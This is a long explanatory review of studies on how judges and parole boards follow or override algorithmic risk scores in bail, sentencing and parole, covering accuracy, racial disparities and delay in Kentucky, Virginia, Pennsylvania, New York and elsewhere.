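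Court records show the results of judges' decisions but not what would have happened under the algorithm's, which is known as the selective labels problem. Because the city assigns cases to judges almost at random, researchers can estimate the missing results. Suppose one judge releases 80 percent of the people whose scores are low enough for the algorithm to release, and 12 percent of those released miss court or are arrested again. Another judge releases 90 percent of a similar group, and this misconduct rate is 14 percent. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone in the group gives 16 percent, which is the estimate for the algorithm. If a judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm has a misconduct rate of 18 percent, that judge's decisions are 2 points worse than the algorithm's.

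The weakest part of this method is extending the line, since no judge released everyone. In their 2023 working paper, Angelova and colleagues report similar results whether they use straight or curved lines, and also when they extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculate a range for the remaining defendants. Their method does not assume that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter one would. The simpler comparison of a strict and a lenient judge relies on that assumption, which amounts to supposing that all judges are equally good at spotting risk.

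Both the working paper and the journal version report that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to the working paper, nearly 70 percent of judges made overrides no better than random choices. On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. If a judge releases the same number of people as the algorithm but more of them offend or miss court, the judge must also be jailing more people who would have done neither. Most of these judges therefore made both kinds of error more often than the algorithm, and defendants also had to wait for their decisions.

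The other 10 percent of judges made more accurate and fairer decisions than the algorithm, so their review brought a benefit as well as a delay.

In Dane County, by contrast, judges imposed needless cash bail less often than the PSA would have. That comparison used the PSA's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues remove any difference in overall harshness and test only how well judges choose whom to release, so a judge could do badly on their test and still improve on a tool whose recommendations are much too strict.

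### What the better judges did differently

A court could not identify the better judges by their override rates. Angelova and colleagues found that the better judges and the others overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for people with similar records. The two groups were also similar in leniency, political affiliation, demographics and years of experience. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

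The two groups seem to have differed mainly in how they used facts that were not in the algorithm. To test this, the researchers built a second model that predicted judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone. It reflects how a judge usually responds to, say, a prior conviction, and leaves out anything the judge noticed about a particular person. The better judges were more accurate than the model of their own decisions, so what they noticed was useful. The weaker judges would have done better by following the model of their decisions, which means responding to the recorded facts in their usual way and ignoring everything else.

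Court records suggest some of the mistakes the weaker judges made. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct, and too little to aggravating risk factors, which predicted it well. They also became much more likely to detain people with low scores after hearing another case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Their accuracy did not detectably improve. The increase in detention was largest for defendants who resembled the people typically arrested for such crimes. This fits the fear of visible mistakes described in the theory section, although a vivid case could also distort a judge's honest estimate of risk.

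The weaker judges used money bail more often than the better judges, and were less accurate about the defendants released on it. Money bail can free a high-risk defendant who can pay and keep a low-risk defendant who can't in jail. The better judges more often required addiction treatment or mental health counselling. Some of their apparent skill at predicting misconduct may therefore be skill at choosing release conditions, for example by knowing what a defendant can afford.

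The judges also reported which facts mattered most when they decided whether to impose money bail. The two groups gave similar answers about the facts that the algorithm already used. Among other facts, the weaker judges put much more weight on demographics, including race, and the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the court records but are consistent with them. They also suggest an inexpensive experiment in which judges receive reliable information about what each defendant can pay, to see whether their overrides improve.

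### Comparisons with judges in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past New York City cases and simulated letting it decide whom to release. They estimated that it could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 42 percent with no increase in what they call crime. Their main analysis uses "crime" to mean missed court dates, because New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court.

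The main simulation handles the missing outcomes in the simplest way, by assuming that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same record. As a check, the researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it matched the detention rates of stricter judges. The algorithm still chose better than the stricter judges did. This check uses known outcomes, but it assumes that lenient and strict judges receive similar cases and that the stricter judges choose from a similar pool of people.

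The 42 percent figure is for a binding rule, so it is a poor estimate of the effect of advice, which Kentucky's judges rejected more than half the time.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, gives judges more benefit of the doubt by asking whether any consistent view of the relative harm of jail and misconduct, combined with any private information, could explain a judge's decisions. Suppose 40 percent of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, while at most 20 percent of the people the judge jails from another group would have missed it if released. If the differences between the groups matter to the judge only because they help predict missed court dates, no such view explains both choices, because a judge who tolerates enough missed dates to release the first group should also have released the second.

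By this standard, at least 20 percent of New York City's judges made systematic mistakes. The test uses the decisions of other judges, who receive similar cases, to set bounds on how the jailed people would have behaved if released. It also requires the researcher to specify which facts a judge may care about for reasons other than prediction. For example, a judge who dislikes jailing young people might have a consistent policy that looks like a mistake if the researcher leaves out age. Rambachan also found that letting an algorithm decide the cases where these mistakes occur would improve on the judges' decisions.

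The figures of 20 and 90 percent are compatible because they measure different things, and they also come from different cities. Rambachan's figure is a minimum, and counts only judges whose decisions are hard to defend under any reasonable set of values. Angelova and colleagues count every judge who chose less accurately than an algorithm, including those who were only slightly worse. Their test also assumes that judges aim only to prevent misconduct, as the law in their city requires. They found similar results across races, ages, levels of education and severity of charges, so a hidden aim that applied to only one of these groups would not explain the overall result.

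### Other explanations for the gap

Judges may treat people with equal scores differently because they know something relevant that the score omits, but the timing in Kentucky makes this explanation less likely. If facts outside the score had made Black defendants riskier than white defendants with the same score, judges should have been harsher towards them before the law as well, and they were not. The estimated racial difference also remains after Albright controls for the charge, the county and the individual answers on the checklist. The missing facts could still matter mainly for the people whom the law newly encouraged judges to release, who were closer to the borderline. Testing that would require comparing how Black and white defendants behaved after release.

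Evidence from the mid-Atlantic city weakens this explanation as a general defence of overrides. Judges there also knew facts outside the score, but nine in ten of them made their decisions less accurate by overriding the recommendations.

Local conditions could explain more of the Kentucky gap. Albright gathered data on 94 judges, including their experience, race and gender, whether they had faced an opponent in the 2010 election, and how often people they released had missed court or faced a new arrest. Albright also added local crime rates and whether the county was rural (fewer than 50,000 people). None of these made the link between a judge's caseload and response to the law much smaller, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included rural counties. With so few judges, the effect of a county's racial make-up is hard to separate from other differences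 between cities and the countryside.

A single state agency assesses defendants in all 120 counties, so differences between pretrial services are unlikely to explain the gap. But Albright's data do not include jail crowding, transport to court or places in treatment programmes. A rural judge with a full jail might have been more willing to follow a recommendation to release someone than a city judge with more room. Even if such differences explained the whole gap, Black defendants would still have gained less from identical recommendations. The remedy would be different, because training judges to avoid prejudice would not relieve jail crowding. Resources are a much weaker explanation in the mid-Atlantic city, where the better and weaker judges worked in the same place and received similar cases.

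The score may also be unfair. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a machine learning tool in New York City would recommend release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested if released. The tool was never given anyone's race, but it can still produce this gap because it uses facts, such as past arrests, that are more common among Black defendants, including many who would neither miss court nor be rearrested. The gap accounted for 77 percent of the overall racial difference in the tool's recommendations, and a simpler tool modelled on a common pretrial assessment did about as badly.

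Removing the reviewer would therefore leave some unequal treatment in place, and a good reviewer might reduce it. In Kentucky, however, a score that was unfair to Black defendants would make the judges' overrides harder to defend. Suppose heavier policing had given Black defendants longer records than white defendants who behaved the same way. A Black defendant would then be less risky than a white defendant with the same score, and a judge who corrected for this would be more lenient towards him. Kentucky's judges were, on average, less lenient towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

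Biased arrest data could also make good judges look bad. A judge might realise that a defendant's long record mostly reflects where he lives, override the tool and release him. If police in his neighbourhood then arrest him again for something they would overlook elsewhere, the override counts as a mistake. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis using only missed court dates, which depend much less on where police patrol, and got similar results. Biased arrest data are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that most of these judges did worse than the algorithm.

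## Judges who override sentencing recommendations

Angelova and colleagues could evaluate bail overrides using only missed court dates and new arrests. Reoffending is a less complete test of a sentence, because the judge must also consider how much punishment the person deserves.

The most detailed evidence comes from Virginia. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how the state's judges used a tool designed to keep low-risk people out of jail and prison. They also counted 28 states that used risk scores at sentencing, and at least seven more where some counties did.

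### How the score became a recommendation

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free prison beds for them, it set a goal of diverting 25 percent of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and decided to use a risk score to select whom to divert. The score came into use statewide in July 2002. It applied only to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines already recommended jail or prison.

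After conviction, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet and added up points for the offence, criminal record, age, sex, employment and marital status. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the 9 added for five or more earlier terms behind bars. If the total fell below a cut-off, the officer ticked a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the front sheet. For someone facing more than 12 months in prison, the alternative was probation or a shorter term in jail. For someone facing 12 months or less, it was probation or another sentence without time behind bars.

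Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. But they could ignore the ticked box without giving a reason, because both the ordinary guideline sentence and the alternative counted as following the guidelines. Overriding the recommendation was even easier than in Kentucky, where a judge had to say a few words on the telephone.

The judge was often not the only reviewer. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while they negotiated. Many pleas seem to have included an agreed sentence that still needed the judge's approval. When Stevenson and Doleac write about judges' decisions, they mean the combined result of the negotiations and the judge's review.

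### Effects on sentences and reoffending

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation mattered by comparing people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who had similar ages, records and guideline sentences. In the tool's first two years, those just above were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer, so the recommendation did change decisions. But judges gave an alternative sentence to only 44 percent of the people recommended for one, and they also gave one to 16 percent of the people whose scores were too high for a recommendation.

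The effect on everyone the tool covered was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac estimated it by comparing eligible and ineligible people before and after July 2002, the same approach Albright used in Kentucky. Their *Online Appendix* (2023) reports that incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, sentence length by about 4 percent and reconviction within three years of sentencing by 0.8 points. Any of these increases could be due to chance. When the three years are counted from release, reconviction rose by 1.6 points, which is less likely to be due to chance, although new felony charges over the same period did not clearly rise. None of the measures shows the fall in incarceration or crime that Virginia wanted.

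The incarceration rate probably stayed the same because judges also reacted when the tool made no recommendation. Its designers meant it only to reduce sentences, but a judge could read a missing recommendation as a warning. In the 2019 analysis, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of people with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. McLaughlin and Spiess, who propose withholding some recommendations, assume that a missing recommendation does not itself count against the defendant, but in Virginia it seems to have done so.

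This also helps explain a more favourable account of the same state. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) reports that, in a study of more than 50,000 convictions, the recommendations made low-risk people more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. People with a ticked box can gain while people without one lose, leaving the total about the same. The article also reports that people returned to jail less often when judges followed the advice, but judges may have followed it mainly for people they correctly thought were safe.

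Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk people should still have reduced crime, even with the same number of people in prison. One reason it did not may be that the tool predicted risk poorly. Its AUC was 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model with more information, including race, but its AUC was only 0.59. They point out that everyone the tool scored had a similar type of offence and no violent record, which makes their risks harder to tell apart than in a mixed group.

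Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend harsher treatment, by raising the top of the guideline range by 50, 100 or 300 percent for people with higher scores. After its introduction, however, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score gave them some protection if a lenient sentence turned out badly. This is the same as Albright's explanation about blame, but the evidence here is more limited because sex offenders made up only 3 percent of the cases.

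The nonviolent tool lost influence quickly. The difference in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, had shrunk a year later, and was too small to distinguish from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk people who received an alternative sentence fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by 2017. Judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful, or stopped noticing the box once the training was over.

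### Who received longer or shorter sentences

The *Online Appendix* compares people with the same score and the same guideline sentence. The percentages below are calculated from its estimates. The last column also compares people before the same judge and adjusts for the risk that the machine learning model predicted.

| Trait | Sentence at the same score and guideline sentence | Same judge and similar predicted risk as well |
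|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% longer | 13% longer |
| Under 23 | 24% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 11% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed | 9% shorter | 7% shorter |
| Married | 6% shorter | 8% shorter |

The racial gap in Virginia counts as added bias, and most of it remains when Black and white defendants face the same judge. In Kentucky, by contrast, most of the racial difference in how judges responded to recommendations came from differences between judges. Training judges to treat people equally could therefore correct more in Virginia than in Kentucky.

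Judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before 2002, so the tool did not create this gap. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change across the state afterwards, although they could not rule out a relative increase of 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences. In 2019 they also found that, among the half of judges who had responded most to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and these judges were also more lenient toward high-scoring white defendants than toward high-scoring Black defendants.

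The leniency towards young and unemployed people comes partly from how the tool assigns points. A 20-year-old with the same score as a 45-year-old usually has a shorter criminal record, because being young adds so many points. A judge who gives more weight to past convictions than the tool does will therefore sentence the younger person more lightly, even without considering age. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence, which reflects the offence and record, removes some of this effect but probably not all.

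### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac simulated full adherence, but the answer depends on an assumption about low-risk people whose guideline sentence was prison. A judge could follow the recommendation for them by choosing either probation or a shorter jail term. These are the estimated changes under each choice:

| Outcome | Low-risk people facing prison get no time behind bars | Low-risk people facing prison get 12 months in jail |
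|---|---|---|
| Incarceration rate, everyone eligible | −19.3 points | −7.3 points |
| Average percentage change in sentence length | −40% | −12% |
| Incarceration rate, under 23 relative to older people | +12.1 points | +7.6 points |
| Incarceration rate, Black relative to white people | +3.4 points | −0.2 points |

Incarceration falls in both versions, but much more if prison turns into probation. The racial result also depends on the assumption. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence to be rated low risk, and the difference was largest among people facing long terms. Turning long prison terms into probation therefore helps white defendants more. Neither racial estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

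Young people become worse off under both assumptions, but only relative to older people. They made up about 27 percent of the eligible group, so the figures imply that their own incarceration rate would still have fallen, by about 10 percentage points under the first assumption and 2 under the second.

These versions leave the sentences of higher-risk people unchanged. Another version gives low-risk people facing prison 12-month jail terms and gives higher-risk people the average sentence for their type of case. In that version, incarceration rises by about 5 points, but the rise is probably artificial, because an average sentence is above zero if even one similar person went to jail. A more serious problem with every version is that judges and prosecutors who had to divert everyone below the cut-off might have become harsher towards everyone above it, or changed the charges that determine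 eligibility.

### Why leniency towards the young need not be an error

Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many legal systems regard them as less to blame because they are more impulsive and more easily influenced by others. Youth is therefore a reason for a longer sentence if the aim is to prevent crime, and for a shorter one if the aim is to punish in proportion to blame.

Suppose a 40-year-old and a 20-year-old commit the same fraud, with reoffending risks of 10 and 20 percent. A judge values preventing a new offence at 10 units, so jail is worth 1 unit of prevention for the older person and 2 for the younger. The judge also values punishment itself, at 2 units for the older person and 0.5 for the younger. The total benefit of jail is then 3 units for the 40-year-old and 2.5 for the 20-year-old. If the judge puts the downsides of a jail term at 2.8 units, the judge jails the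 40-year-old and releases the 20-year-old, who is more likely to reoffend, despite having predicted both risks correctly.

A study that measured only reoffending would count judges' reluctance to jail teenagers as a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research on bail overestimated judges' errors because the same reluctance probably affects bail decisions. Their explanation is plausible, but it cannot account for all the poor overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, where Angelova and colleagues found similar results across age groups. Blame is also a much weaker justification before trial, when the court has not convicted the defendant.

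Leniency towards young defendants seems to lead to some additional crime. People just above Virginia's cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven. These effects are surprisingly large for such a modest difference in sentences, so their exact size is doubtful. The estimates for people under 23 were similar but too imprecise to be statistically significant. A judge who is lenient with a young defendant because of reduced blame accepts some extra risk to the public, and people can disagree about how much is reasonable.

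Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that the pattern of departures from the recommendations suggests judges had aims other than those the tool was designed to serve. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that evidence on when overrides improve decisions is limited.

### How to tell a reason from bias

Researchers can make any pattern of overrides look reasonable if they can invent an aim to fit it. Deciding in advance which aims count helps prevent this. In *Understanding Racial Disparities in Criminal Court Outcomes*, Bushway, Jordan and colleagues (2025) first define an optimal court outcome and then interpret racial disparities against that standard. Such a standard could allow a shorter sentence for a young defendant because of reduced blame, but it would provide no comparable reason to give a Black defendant a longer one.

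Judges' claim to favor leniency towards young defendants can be checked against written law and earlier practice. Every state has a separate justice system for juveniles, and several, including Florida and Georgia, have special provisions for young adults. Judges who hold this aim should also show leniency in cases without a risk score and in cases decided before the tool existed. This evidence is not enough on its own, because long-standing practices can also reflect prejudice.

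A genuine reason should also apply to everyone it describes. If judges shorten sentences because young people are less to blame, a 20-year-old Black defendant should benefit as much as a 20-year-old white defendant with the same charge and record. A researcher could test this by measuring the effect of youth on sentences separately for each race. If only white defendants benefited, judges would be applying a sound reason in a biased way.

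Judges might instead say that Black defendants were riskier than white defendants with the same scores, in ways the tool missed. The last column of the table above tests part of this claim by adding predictions from the machine learning model, which used race and more facts than the tool did. The racial gap barely changed. The model could not include anything that judges learned only in court, so a fuller test would compare reoffending among Black and white people who had the same score and received the same sentence. If judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard, the Black defendants they diverted would reoffend less often than the white defendants they diverted.

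Even that comparison needs a fair measure of reoffending, but *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that rearrest data magnify racial disparities. Stevenson and Doleac mainly used new felony convictions, which only reduces the problem, because a conviction usually begins with an arrest.

An experiment with invented cases avoids many of these difficulties, because the researcher can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave judges such cases and varied the defendant's wealth. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* reports that risk information made the judges' sentences more severe for relatively poor defendants but not for affluent ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that the score may have triggered negative stereotypes about poor people. Poverty does not make someone more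 to blame for the same crime, so this difference is much harder to defend than leniency towards the young.

The result seems to conflict with the shorter sentences that unemployed people received in Virginia. But unemployment added points to Virginia's score, so judges there may have been correcting for a factor they thought unfair. The Virginia comparison also covers only people who had a score, while the experiment measured the effect of adding one. The judges in the experiment knew that nobody would go to jail because of their answers, so the gap could be larger or smaller in real courtrooms.

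### What judges thought of the tools

Virginia's judges disagreed widely about whether a risk score belonged in sentencing. One judge told Garrett and Monahan, "I also don't go to psychics." In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38 percent said they relied primarily on their own experience.

Garrett and Monahan studied Virginia in *Assessing Risk* partly because the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposals for criminal law, had praised the state as a leader in using risk scores to divert people from prison. In the 2016 fiscal year, individual judges there gave alternative sentences to between 7 and 85 percent of their low-risk defendants. Small caseloads or different types of case may explain some of this variation, but a defendant's chance of diversion clearly depended on more than the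 score.

Judges override recommendations only partly because they are hostile to the tool. Most judges surveyed agreed that the risk of reoffending should matter in these cases, but most also said they lacked adequate alternatives to incarceration. Judges were more likely to divert low-risk people in places with services such as mental health treatment. A judge with no treatment programme nearby may accept the forecast but still override the recommendation, and a more accurate score would not change that decision.

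Judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored the risk assessment tool that the state introduced in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and officials about it. The judges called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it. The state sentencing commission's first analysis found no effect on sentences. Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part. They were probably more familiar with risk tools than most judges, so the sample is unlikely to overstate how little judges used this one.

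The Pennsylvania instrument adds up points to a score between 0 and 18. If the score is low or high, the judge sees a small box with the words "Additional Information", which is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the person's background. The instrument does not recommend a sentence, and the judge cannot tell from the box whether the risk is low or high. An earlier design showed the score, but the commission removed it after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias.

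Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms cannot explain the judges' behaviour. Each county already had its own habits about when to order reports, the commission had removed much of the information the tool could give judges, and judges received poor information about the tool. A judge who orders a report in nearly every case learns nothing from a box suggesting one. The box contains no forecast, so a judge who ignores it is not rejecting a forecast, though this may look like algorithm aversion.

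### Time before sentence

None of these studies measures how much a risk tool delays sentencing. In Virginia, officials have to complete the risk worksheet between conviction and sentence, but Stevenson and Doleac do not report how long this takes. The added delay may be small, because the same officials already fill in worksheets for the sentencing guidelines.

The Pennsylvania tool could add much more delay, since following its advice means waiting for a report. Pruss says the tool could lengthen detention and create unfunded work for probation departments, but doesn't estimate either effect. Probation officers had warned that it would burden already overwhelmed departments, and the state gave those departments no additional resources. Judges have probably avoided most of this delay by ignoring the tool's advice.

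Some people would wait for the report in jail. If the court then imposes a longer jail or prison term, it will usually count the time already served, so the wait may not add to their total time in custody. Someone who receives probation has no such term to subtract those days from, so the delay could do the most harm to the low-risk people the tool is supposed to help.

Measuring the delay would require the dates of conviction, report request, report completion and sentencing, and whether the person was in custody. In Pennsylvania, comparing cases from before and after July 2020 would not be enough, because the pandemic was disrupting the courts at the same time. Comparing cases just either side of the score that triggers the box would avoid that problem, but only if enough judges acted on the box.

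## Parole boards and risk scores

A parole board decides whether someone who has served the minimum term of a prison sentence may serve the rest in the community under supervision. Its members read a file, usually interview the applicant, and vote. Alaska Public Media's *Lawmakers question low rates of parole at board member confirmation hearing* (2026) reports that Steve Meyer, who joined Alaska's board in 2016, told legislators that the file covers a person's crimes, conduct in prison and courses taken there. He compared it to a map, because members don't know the terrain until they meet the applicant. The Lens' *Hearing at Loyola gives a rare look ‘behind the curtain’* (2026) describes a Louisiana hearing where three members questioned prisoners over Zoom about accountability, rehabilitation and plans for life outside, and announced their decisions immediately.

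Many boards also see a risk score. An interview can add facts that the score lacks, such as a job offer, along with noise such as an applicant's nerves.

### Why parole delays last for years

Most of the waiting in parole comes after a refusal, because the applicant cannot have another hearing for a set period. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, report that New York's board can impose a wait of up to two years, and that two years is the default. The board granted parole at about 20 percent of hearings between 2012 and 2015. An applicant with a one in five chance at each hearing would be refused four times on average before release, which adds eight years at the default interval unless the sentence ends first. Prison Policy Initiative's *Parole in Perspective* puts the 2024 grant rate at about 20 percent in California and 4 percent in South Carolina.

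Strictly, only the wait for a hearing is review delay. The years in prison after a refusal result from the decision itself, and if the refusal was a mistake, they count toward L, the loss from one error in the net-gain formula. A mistaken refusal does more harm when the prisoner must wait longer to reapply. Louisiana raised that wait from two years to five in 2024, according to Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026). In August 2025, four of five board members voted to release Ray Soileau, but the one vote against was enough to keep him in prison. He was nearing the final years of a 14-year sentence, so he may finish it before he can apply again.

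Waits for the hearing itself can also be long. *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Vera Institute of Justice, a US research and reform group, found that four of the 19 seats on New York's parole board were vacant. Caseloads had at times passed 1,000 per commissioner, compared with 250 to 300 in states such as Florida and New Jersey. The vacancies caused significant delays and left some panels with two members instead of three, which meant they could deadlock. Courts overturn only about 11 percent of New York's parole refusals, and applicants who win on appeal get a new interview rather than release.

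Alabama publishes regular official counts of its decisions, most recently in the Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *June 2026 Monthly Statistical Report* (2026):

| Fiscal year | Decisions | Refusals | Grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6,998 | 3,151 | 55% |
| 2019 | 4,446 | 3,078 | 31% |
| 2023 | 3,791 | 3,479 | 8% |
| 2025 | 2,562 | 1,973 | 23% |
| 2026, first nine months | 2,214 | 1,759 | 21% |

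The report gives no waiting times, but the board's daily results show postponements. The Alabama Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Decisions for Tuesday, September 23, 2025* (2025) lists 24 decisions and one hearing moved to a later date. In parole, the quality of the decision clearly matters more than the speed of the hearing. If each of the 1,973 refusals in 2025 meant one more year in prison, the total would be 1,973 years, though many of the refusals may have been right. By comparison, Kentucky's release of low-risk arrestees without a judge saved about 25 years of jail time annually, spread over several times as many people.

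Removing the reviewer would not by itself speed up release, because prisoners stay in prison until somebody orders their release. A state would also have to change that default. Heller and colleagues point to Hawaii, which must, with very few exceptions, parole people assessed as low risk, and to Michigan, where the board can release many low-risk people without an interview.

### Machine learning forecasts in Pennsylvania

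Pennsylvania's parole board began receiving machine learning forecasts in 2012, after people on parole had committed several murders. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2016) evaluated the forecasts, which Berk had helped develop. The forecasts came from a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees from past cases and, for each new case, forecasts the outcome that the most trees predict. The possible outcomes were no arrest after release, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or an arrest for a violent crime. Board members saw the forecast and a rating of its reliability as low, medium or high, based on how consistently the method produced that forecast.

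From July to December 2012, staff could not prepare every forecast in time. When a forecast was late, the board held the hearing without it, so the new tool did not make applicants wait. These gaps also created something close to a randomised trial, because a late forecast seemed to have nothing to do with the applicant. Applicants with and without forecasts were similar in age, race, criminal record and prison conduct. The one large difference was that 54 percent of those with forecasts were in prison for violent crimes, compared with 34 percent of those without, because staff gave these cases priority.

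Berk focused on 14,283 people at their first parole hearing. The board released 62 percent of those without a forecast and 58 percent of those with one. Berk considers this difference probably too small to matter. Part of it may come from the imbalance between the groups. The board released people convicted of violent crimes about 10 percentage points less often than others, so a group whose share of such people was 20 points higher would have a release rate about 2 points lower.

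The board's choices already followed the forecasts to some extent before it saw any, since it had much of the same information, including an older risk score. These are the release rates for people in prison for nonviolent crimes whose forecasts had high reliability:

| Forecast | Board did not see it | Board saw it |
|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Arrest for a nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% |
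| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% |

The 15-point drop in the last row is the clearest sign of an effect on decisions. But Berk does not say how many people that row covers, and the equivalent figures for people in prison for violent crimes were 40 and 41 percent.

Berk also asked whether the board released a different mix of people when it had forecasts. He trained a second model to imitate the decisions that members made with forecasts, then applied it to 5,153 people whose forecasts had come too late for the board to use. The model predicted release for 48 percent of the people the board had refused, and refusal for 17 percent of those it had released. Berk concludes that a substantial number of decisions might have been different with forecasts, but warns against taking the figures literally.

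That warning is important because the model matched the board's decisions only about 70 percent of the time, so its predictions would differ from roughly 30 percent of decisions even if the forecasts had changed nothing. If the board released 62 percent of this group, the projected reversals come to 29 percent of cases, about what the model's errors alone would produce. The projected reversals also imply a release rate of about 70 percent, well above the board's actual rate of 58 percent when it had forecasts. The mix may have changed, but the projected reversals are weak evidence that it did.

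To study rearrest, Berk used a longer period and compared 10,381 people whose hearings took place before or after the forecasts became routine, allowing for a steady trend over time. The odds of an arrest under supervision, relative to no arrest, fell by 19 percent for nonviolent crimes and 34 percent for violent crimes. Given Berk's reported starting odds, the share of people arrested for a nonviolent crime fell from about 31 to 27 percent, and the share arrested for a violent crime fell from about 3.3 to 2.3 percent.

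A combined fall of 5 percentage points is surprisingly large for forecasts that barely changed the pattern of releases. To produce that fall by swapping people with a 60 percent chance of arrest for people with a 20 percent chance, the board would have had to replace one in eight of those it released. Berk acknowledges that chance, or some other change in prisons or supervision at the time, could have inflated the result, though he knew of no such change. When he allowed for a curved trend over time, the estimates stayed about the same size but became too uncertain to rule out the possibility that the forecasts had no effect. The briefings that came with the forecasts may also have led members to read the rest of the file more carefully.

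The study is still encouraging for human review, because Berk found no sign that letting members depart from the forecasts made the public less safe than before. Berk does not report effects by race, so the study provides no evidence about added bias.

### Refusing people with low scores in New York

New York's parole board adopted the COMPAS risk score after a 2011 law directed it to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. The board may still refuse parole to someone with a low score, and state law forbids a release that would make the original crime seem less serious. Retribution is therefore a lawful reason to refuse parole, as it is for a harsher sentence.

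Laqueur and Copus estimated what this freedom costs. They built a model from 91 facts about 4,168 men who left prison on parole between 2012 and 2015, and used it to predict arrests within three years. Its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. They then ranked everyone who had applied by predicted risk, and asked what would have happened if the board had released the safest people first. The table shows two alternatives for 2015, one that releases more people without raising arrest rates and one that releases the same number of people but tries to minimise violent arrests:

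| | Actual | If the predictions hold for people the board refused | If those people are twice as risky as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate, with arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest, at the same release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, at the same release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |

Even under the cautious assumption in the last column, the board could have more than doubled releases. Laqueur and Copus also predict that 35 percent of applicants would have been rearrested if the board had released everyone, compared with an average of 31 percent among those it chose to release. If that is right, the board kept four in five applicants in prison and lowered the rearrest rate by 4 percentage points.

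These estimates depend on how the people who were refused parole would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem again. Parole allows a check that bail does not, because most prisoners are eventually released when their sentences end. Laqueur and Copus followed 6,784 men who were refused parole and later released this way, typically about nine months after their last hearing. The model predicted their overall arrests well but underestimated arrests for violent crimes, predicting a rate of 9 percent when the observed rate was 11.7 percent.

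A second check used 2017, when the release rate rose to 31 percent after the governor appointed new commissioners. The model predicted that 15 percent of the people released that year would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the additional releases account for the whole underestimate, those people were about 50 percent riskier than predicted. Both results fall within the cautious assumption. However, the first check leaves out people serving life sentences whom the board never releases, because their sentences have no end date. The board is likely to worry most about these people.

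Laqueur and Copus cannot tell whether commissioners predict badly or care about things other than risk, though some of the pattern suggests other aims. About 1 percent of the people on parole for second-degree murder had a new violent arrest, compared with almost 12 percent of those on parole for third-degree burglary. A board that wanted only to prevent violence would treat many people convicted of murder as good candidates. Commissioners may think that murderers deserve longer in prison, or may fear the headlines if one of them kills again. The estimates show what the board gives up by pursuing those aims, but not whether the aims are wrong. They also compare the board with a purpose-built model, so they don't show how well New York would do by following COMPAS.

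Heller and colleagues studied the reasons commissioners gave in 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in refusal, covering 122 people serving life sentences. In 85 percent of the hearings, the applicant had low COMPAS scores for violence and arrest. Commissioners cited only the original crime in 60 percent of refusals, only public safety in 10 percent, and both in 30 percent.

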